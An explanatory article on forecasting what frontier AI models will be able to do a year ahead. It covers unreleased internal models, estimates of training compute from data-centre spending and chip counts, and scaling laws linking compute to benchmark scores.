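# Forecasting what frontier AI systems will be able to do a year ahead

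## What is being forecast, and what an outside observer can see

Forecasting AI capabilities means using current evidence to estimate which tasks AI systems will be able to do at a later date, and how well. Forecasts usually concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. In late 2026, the developers at or near the frontier include OpenAI with its GPT models, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. Staff at these companies make forecasts, and so do outsiders, who have much less information. Many outsiders use public databases on models, chips and data centres from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021.

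Governments want such forecasts partly because a list of what AI does badly no longer stays valid for long. Until about a decade ago, anyone could name simple tasks that people did easily and machines did badly, such as recognising an object in a photograph, and expect that to remain true for years. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has stable limits of this kind, so policymakers have to think about risks that nobody can observe yet.

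### The present model and next year's model

Testers can learn part of what an existing model can do by running it. Each test covers only some tasks, and the score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get the model's best performance. What the best model will be able to do in twelve months can only be forecast, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

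A forecast needs a starting level as well as a growth rate, so mistakes about the present carry over into it. If a forecaster has the growth rate right but, because of weak elicitation, puts today's level at half its true value, the forecast for next year will also be half the true value. If the tests miss a larger share of capability with each generation of models, the estimated growth rate will be too low as well, and the gap will widen.

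### Which model counts as the best

"The best model" can mean the best in existence, the best that customers can use, or the best from one particular developer. These differ for commercial reasons. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how a model spends months inside the company while staff test and refine it, and how the company may keep a strong model for its own researchers because selling access would give competitors the same tool. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls a company's use of its own AI systems "internal deployment".

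In a more recent case, three Anthropic models were still unreleased in early November 2026, though their training had ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anyone who assumed that Anthropic's best public model at the time was its best model was behind the company's actual progress by an amount that outsiders could not measure.

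The word "released" can also be ambiguous in a forecast, because one model can be released as more than one product. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two products with the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two may well score differently on a hacking test.

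The ranking also depends on the measure. Eight days later, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the company's "new frontier model". Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, ahead of Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a separate test, which covers professional work, after leaving out nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable.

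The definition can also change the shape of a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that, from the public models alone, Anthropic's progress could be read as continuing at its old pace except for a single jump with Claude Mythos. He argues that this reading fails once the internal models are added to the chart. A forecast about products can use the best released model, which is the easiest to check, but a forecast about risks inside the companies has to concern the best existing model, whether or not it has been released.

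### From money to useful work

A company's budget affects what its models eventually do for users, and outsiders can see some of the steps in between far better than others. Large listed companies publish their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) every quarter. They disclose much less about how much of it goes to AI, or how they divide their computing power between training new models and running existing ones for customers. For privately held developers, outsiders often rely on estimates. One in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

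The money buys or rents chips. Chip makers publish their revenue but rarely how many chips each customer received, so analysts estimate shipments from sales data.

Developers then use some of the chips to train models. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages consist of a vast number of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

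Training compute is mostly an estimated link. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a recurring assessment of developers' openness, places it, together with training data, among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Where the developer is silent, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips really achieve (typically 30 to 50% in large runs). Epoch AI's *Estimation* works this through for iGPT-L, a version of the image model ImageGPT from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3:

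2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Even without hardware details, analysts can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose training compute they know. These estimates are useless for studying how compute affects scores, because they are based on the scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave the estimates out of such studies.

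Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value about nine times in ten. For the best-documented models, the range runs from a third of the estimate to three times it. The range widens to a factor of 10 either way for the middle grade and about 31 for the lowest, "speculative". GPT-4's estimate is graded speculative because it depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

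A model's capability depends on algorithms and data as well as training compute, because better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶. Developers guard information about these efficiency gains more closely than any other input to the forecast. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's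 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies.

A trained model usually stays secret until the developer announces it, though the law has begun to require a little disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 obliges developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how a model has been used to develop or test other models. Neither specifies which facts about internally deployed models developers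 should disclose or make public. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report, among other things, the share of internal computing that goes to these models, which would help outsiders predict what the models can do. This would also reveal some of a company's research strategy to competitors, so the paper suggests giving rounded summaries to the public and details to regulators. A few outsiders already have more access than others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

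Test results are the most visible link after money. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers commonly publish a table of benchmark scores on the day they release a model. But they choose which tests to show and which harness to use, the harness being the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Documentation can also be late or missing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came after a significant delay.

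Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. In the 2010 ImageNet challenge, an early image recognition contest, the best system misclassified 28.2% of the pictures, Karnofsky recounts, while the better of two human annotators in a comparison erred on 5.1%. Five years later the best system beat that annotator. When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one, whose scores do not continue the old series. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters therefore cannot predict scores on the tests that would challenge future models, because nobody has written those tests yet.

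The last link in the chain is useful work, which is hard to observe even for people inside the companies. Second Thoughts notes that benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained, with a clear criterion of success, whereas much paid work depends on colleagues, unwritten context and shifting goals. Even models with the highest benchmark scores can fall short at real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark results.

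### Growth rates, and a way to check them

Several quantities in this chain, including spending and training compute, have grown by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line on this scale.

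The doubling time is the time that a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. With a doubling time of *d* days, 365/*d* doublings fit into a year, so the quantity grows in one year by a factor of

2^(365/*d*).

If the doubling time *d* is 131 days, the yearly growth factor is 2^(365/131), or about 6.9. Small errors in *d* change this considerably, since 120 days gives a factor of 8.2 and 145 days gives 5.7. Replacing 365 with another number of days gives the effect of a delay. On the 131-day trend, a model 90 days ahead of the best public model would exceed it by a factor of 2^(90/131), or about 1.6. The formula does not suit benchmark scores in per cent, because a score above 50 per cent cannot double.

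A straight line through past data is weak evidence by itself, since several curves may fit the same points and then diverge. To backtest a forecasting method, an analyst fits the curve to data up to some past date, forecasts the period after it and compares the forecast with what happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly compares candidate curves by how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Backtests are limited because modern language models have existed for only a few years, which leaves few separate twelve-month periods to test on. An analyst who already knows what happened in those periods may also choose a method that fits them.

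### Why twelve months

A year normally spans several model releases. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With more than one developer working at that pace, a single late or disappointing model won't necessarily change year-end capabilities much. A forecast for next month, by contrast, can fail because one company postponed a launch.

Much of the hardware for the coming year is also settled. Large data centres take a long time to plan and build, and their owners order chips well in advance, so many of the machines that will train the models of late 2027 are already running, under construction or on order. A forecaster looking five years ahead has to guess at investments that no board has approved. There are no similar advance signs of new algorithms, whether the forecast covers one year or five.

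A year-ahead forecast can soon be checked against the result, provided that it was specific. It has to fix the date, the measure and the meaning of "best model", and it should give a range with a stated probability. It should also name the version of the measure. For example, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on 4 November 2026 it announced a new statistical method for doing so. A forecaster who predicted a score under the old method may have to convert it before checking it against the result.

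Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence for such a forecast. Spending records and chip data show the resources going into training. Scaling experiments measure how a model's error or score changes with its size, data or training compute. Benchmark trends track the scores of successive models. An evaluation of a single new model records what it did with a particular harness and budget. Company records cover unreleased models and the use of AI in the company's own research, but outsiders see only what the company shares. Comparing earlier forecasts with what happened shows the size and direction of past errors.

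## From spending on data centres to training compute

Companies pay for buildings, power equipment and chips many months before they finish training a model with them, so their capital expenditure is an early sign of how much training compute they could use. Forecasters estimate that amount by working out how many chips the money buys, how much electricity the chips need and how many operations they perform per second. They then have to guess what share of the chips a single training run will use, and for how long.

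### Capital expenditure in 2025, 2026 and 2027

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). By the spring of 2026 they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). After the third-quarter results in October, The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) put the total at about $750 billion, 83% more than in 2025.

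Amazon accounts for roughly $220 billion of this and Alphabet for up to $205 billion. Microsoft and Meta also kept to their earlier guidance in October, but published figures for Microsoft differ. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) gave $190 billion in the spring, while LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives $175 billion for Microsoft and about $150 billion for Meta. Part of the difference may arise because Microsoft's financial year begins in July. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, about 30% more than a year earlier but less than the $50.67 billion analysts had expected.

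Companies usually give their first full spending figure for a new year with their results in late January or February, so a forecaster in December 2026 has to rely mainly on analysts for 2027. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers (the operators of the largest cloud data centres) could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about 55% above the 2026 total if the estimate covers the same four companies, which is not certain.

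These totals overstate what the companies spend on AI chips. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for instance. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and maintenance of existing systems.

### From dollars to power and chips

Analysts usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts of IT power, the electrical power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and lighting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At that price, $750 billion would pay for almost 20 gigawatts. The real figure for AI must be lower because part of the money goes to other things.

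Outsiders can also estimate how much hardware a data centre holds by looking at the site instead of company accounts. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images, then counts the cooling units around each building. All the power that the chips draw turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans indicate how much hardware is inside. Where another reference value was available, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has made larger errors, once mistaking air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimating 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

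The number of accelerators (specialised AI chips) is the power divided by the power needed per accelerator. The power per accelerator includes its share of the surrounding processors, memory and network equipment, which can add about 75% to the chip's own consumption. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site contains, Epoch AI infers them from records of which chips each company bought in the previous quarter.

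### A training run on a site of 946 megawatts

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and also serves Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor. It is a good example for a conversion because SpaceX disclosed the site's chips in the filing for its stock-market listing: 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200, 110,000 GB300, and later at least 220,000 more GB300. The servers for these 440,000 accelerators draw about 830 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds 14% for other IT equipment, which puts the site's IT power at 946 megawatts.

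The calculation has five factors:

- The IT power is 946 megawatts, or 946,000 kilowatts.
- Each accelerator needs 2.15 kilowatts, which is the site's IT power divided by the disclosed number of chips.
- Each accelerator performs at most 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This follows from Epoch AI's figure of 2.20 × 10²¹ for the whole site, and refers to calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format that the institute believes most frontier training runs use.
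- Utilisation is 40%, the assumption in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development that a group of forecasters published in 2025.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.

Dividing the power by the power per accelerator gives the number of chips, and multiplying by the other factors gives the training compute:

(946,000 / 2.15) × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

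The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026 was for Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would be about fifteen times as large. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 30%, or of 50% | 5.7 × 10²⁷, or 9.5 × 10²⁷ |
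| Run of 60 days, or of 270 days | 4.6 × 10²⁷, or 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator | 6.5 × 10²⁷ |
| IT power wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way | 5.4 × 10²⁷, or 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the site | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

A run with 16-bit numbers on half the site at 30% utilisation would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷. Utilisation is also less certain than it appears in the table, because engineers often state it relative to a chip's 16-bit speed. Runs with 8-bit numbers tend to achieve a smaller share of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is higher.

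The share of the site used for a training run is the hardest factor to know from outside. Epoch AI warns that a data centre is not necessarily a single training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers, because the operator may divide it among customers and tasks. A developer can also link several campuses for one run, but this is still uncommon, and so far developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

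The site with the most power may not be the one that could support the largest training run. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has 1,037 megawatts and has overtaken Colossus 2. A report of the same date in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Analysts therefore often measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.1 million.

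### How long each step takes

Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 on 28 February 2025. Epoch AI's timeline puts the first 110,000 accelerators in operation by 19 October, less than eight months later, the second group by early April 2026, and the full 946 megawatts by mid-June. xAI saved time by starting next to an existing building and installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is slower. It appears in Epoch AI's data from December 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents around January 2028.

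Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating about three months after they are sold, so sales data give a little advance notice of new capacity. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. If that lag holds, Broadcom's chips alone would add nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2 around the end of the year.

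A 100-day run that started on the complete site in mid-June 2026 would have ended in late September. The developer would then train the model further and test it. One of the Anthropic models mentioned earlier was still unreleased in early November, although its training had ended in July. If the further training and testing took four months, customers would get the model in January 2027, almost two years after the land clearing. Much of the capital spending in late 2026 will therefore affect the models of 2028 more than those of 2027. For a forecast twelve months ahead, spending in 2025 and early 2026 is more relevant than the newest quarterly figure.

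Construction plans also slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than it had by mid-year. Epoch AI now expects the site's next expansion in February 2027. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Projections like Epoch AI's are still more reliable than an extrapolated spending curve because they are based on visible buildings and equipment.

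### Why training compute has grown faster than spending

The four companies' capital expenditure will have grown by a factor of about 1.8 from 2025 to 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, and chips take up a growing part of some budgets. The training compute of frontier language models has grown faster still, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave a factor of 5 in November 2026.

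The difference between 2.5 and 5 matters for a forecast, because over two years they compound to growth of about 6 times and 25 times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) collected data on the large clusters of chips that companies, governments and universities use for AI. More and better chips doubled the performance of the leading clusters every nine months, or again about 2.5 times a year. Yet the clusters kept pace with training runs that grew by 4 to 5 times a year.

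Longer training runs explain part of this. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and 2.5 × 1.4 is 3.5. Private companies, which do nearly all frontier training, also expanded their clusters faster than governments and universities did. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest single data centre has risen 3.3 times a year since August 2024. The estimate is based on only ten record-holding observations, and when the analysts varied the data within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. Multiplying 3.3 by the growth in training time gives about 4.6, close to the observed growth in training compute.

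Individual developers have also expanded faster than the chip market. OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), its computing power grew roughly fourfold each year, since newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI also reports that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

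Some of these sources of growth will run out. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027 on the current trend. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth rate. They could still take a larger share of the world's chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the 20.2 million it counts as sold by then.

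### Counting the models above a threshold

Forecasts of training compute can help estimate how many models will exceed legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025 and since withdrawn, used a threshold of 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for training and then estimated how developers would divide it between large and small models. Its 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) took a similar approach and projected 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

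Later counts offer only a weak check on Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, in a count that seems to date from 2025, since Epoch treats Google's video model Veo 2 as recent. The number would have to triple by the end of 2028 to reach the lower end of the forecast interval, which is quite possible at the growth rates above. But the count leaves out undisclosed models and includes some whose compute the analysts inferred from test scores. A low count in 2028 could mean that the forecast was wrong or only that companies had become more secretive.

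The record for the largest known run has the same weakness. If the largest run had grown 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would have reached around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, yet Grok 4 still held the record in Epoch AI's list that month. There appears to be no public hardware-based estimate of training compute for closed 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so analysts have to use indirect clues. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Claude Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. This is some evidence of an unusually large training run, but price also depends on demand and on how many chips the company can spare.

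### Experiments, users and the final run

A developer uses most of its chips for work other than training the next model it will release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to final training runs, including that of GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI took the company's total computing costs from press reports, then estimated what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run of each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It did not count the trial runs that prepare for a final run.

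In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development and inference, which means running finished models for users, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs took a tenth of the research half, as estimated for 2024, they used about 5% of the total. OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, and averaged around 900,000 if it grew at a steady rate. At 40% utilisation, that average capacity could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Final runs would have used 5% of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, spread over all the models the company trained. The 5% is a guess, since the 2024 estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI reports that research and experiments outweigh final runs at other developers too.

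A company can also change how it divides its chips among different uses. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would shift its chips towards automated research by 2027, with about 35% for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, and 20% each for training runs and outside customers. Doubling the share given to a final training run would increase that run's compute as much as doubling the company's whole fleet of chips, but the change would not show up in its accounts.

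The compute used for a final training run can fall even while a developer's total compute grows. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Developers had found that they could improve a model greatly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. OpenAI could get a better product quickly by applying these methods to a smaller model, because a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more time and more experiments. Meanwhile, the company's total computing power roughly quadrupled over the year. A forecast that applied that growth rate to the next flagship model would therefore have predicted an increase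 in training compute, when Epoch AI's estimate is that it fell.

Epoch AI expected training runs to grow again because OpenAI now had much more computing power relative to the size of its runs. This may well have happened with GPT-6 Astra, but no estimate has been published, so nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### Shortages of power, memory and money

Of all the constraints on data centres, electricity has changed their design most visibly. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 projects above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest are proposed AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to generate their own power off the grid. This can avoid a long wait for a grid connection, but the developer then needs turbines, fuel and permits, and a delay in getting any of them delays the use of the chips.

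Memory chips are also scarce. Each accelerator needs a large amount of fast memory beside it, so the shortage limits how many can be completed. Mint reported steep price rises in spring 2026, along with shortages of fibre-optic cabling, electric power and suitable land. Samsung, one of the main suppliers, expected the shortage of AI memory to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine.

Shortages weaken the link between dollars and computing power. Business Standard reported that Meta raised its 2026 budget partly because components had become more expensive, and the part of the increase that covers higher prices buys no additional chips. If all prices rose by 10%, $750 billion would buy only what $682 billion bought before. Todd writes that the price of renting computing power, which had been falling by around 30% a year, rose by 30% within four months in early 2026. A forecaster who has both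 spending data and counts of chips or megawatts should give more weight to the counts.

Money may become a limit later. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for a second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion, and it issued $28.7 billion of debt that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic, whose planned infrastructure costs far more than the company earns, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

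### The ceiling for 2027

In a one-year forecast, data on spending and construction mainly give an upper limit on the size of a training run. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.5 gigawatts and 3.61 × 10²¹ operations per second in February 2027. A 100-day run on the entire site at 40% utilisation would use about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The next larger site in Epoch AI's projections, Google's Goodnight, should reach about 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. A 100-day run starting there that month would end in January 2028, too late for a forecast that closes in December 2027.

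The historical trend reaches this limit by July 2027. If training compute grows fivefold each year from Grok 4, a run that month would use about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would occupy all of the expanded Colossus 2 for 100 days, although several companies share the site. To go much further in 2027, a developer would have to train for longer or combine several sites, and either is possible. The limit is therefore approximate, but a forecast that needs a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 would conflict with the hardware companies are building.

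Spending data do not set a comparable lower limit on training compute. They do not show how much of its hardware a developer will use to train its next model, which can be less than it used for the last one, as with GPT-5. They also do not show how much a larger training run improves a model's test scores.

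## How well training compute predicts test scores

Researchers study the link between training compute and test scores in two ways. In a controlled experiment, a developer trains a series of small models with the same data and methods, fits a curve to their results and extends it to a larger model. Outsiders lack the training data and method details to do this for frontier models, but they can fit a curve to published results for many models from different developers. Controlled experiments have tended to give smaller errors, but they keep the training methods fixed, and those methods will change before next year's models appear.

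Most of the standard forecasting techniques date from 2020 to 2024, when larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. Since then, developers have also raised scores through reinforcement learning and by letting models compute for longer before they answer, but formulas based on pretraining compute don't include either method.

### Loss as a function of compute

The usual measure of error in pretraining is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better models have a lower loss, but the loss can never reach zero on real text because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one.

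A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute. The simplest one for loss is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are fitted numbers, with b negative. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, reducing it by 11%.

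OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of this formula on a frontier model. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

Loss on code says little about what a model can do for a programmer, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short Python functions. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and a similar power law for the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed:

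−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the one group in the published chart and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, because a pass rate close to zero is too hard to measure. Forecasters often want to know about the problems that small models never solve. OpenAI hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become common in the field. But the GPT-4 Technical Report did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders could not reuse the curve for other models.

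A later study, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), extended the formula to repeated attempts. It uses pass@k, the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts:

−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k) / C^α(k)

All three coefficients depend on k. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the exponent α rose as k increased. A researcher can therefore make a score more or less predictable by changing the number of attempts. More attempts also help when pass rates are near zero, since a small model that nearly always fails may still succeed once in a hundred tries.

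### From loss to task scores

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, where accuracy starts at chance level and cannot exceed 100%, so a plain power law fits the scores badly. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts accuracy in two steps.

They trained 16 small models, the "ladder", with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and varying amounts of data. The first step predicts each model's loss on the correct answers of a benchmark from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

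L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Using parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) separately matters because developers often train a small model on far more data than would minimise loss for the same compute, to make it cheap to run. Such a model can have the same total training compute, roughly 6 × N × D, as a larger model trained on less data, so total compute alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

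The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This curve is flat near chance level, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The researchers fitted it to about 1,400 snapshots saved while the ladder models were training.

They then predicted the scores of two much larger models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder had used about 1% of the compute of these two models combined. On four benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, both predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, so the errors on the other four must have averaged about 6 points or more. An earlier version of the paper put the average for those four at 6.9.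 The benchmarks with large errors were mostly those on which scores also fluctuated from one training snapshot to the next, and one of them, OpenBookQA, has only 500 questions. A forecaster can measure these fluctuations on a small model to learn in advance which predictions to distrust.

Is the intermediate step necessary? When Bhagia and colleagues left it out and predicted accuracy directly from N and D, the average error exceeded 30 points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their team at Apple ran 130 training experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a direct formula for accuracy Q:

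−log Q = A / C^α

Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that chance level counted as zero. Suppose a model scores 40% and α is 0.2. The negative natural logarithm of 0.40 is 0.92. Ten times the compute reduces it to 0.58, which corresponds to a score of 56%, and another tenfold increase in compute raises the score to 69%.

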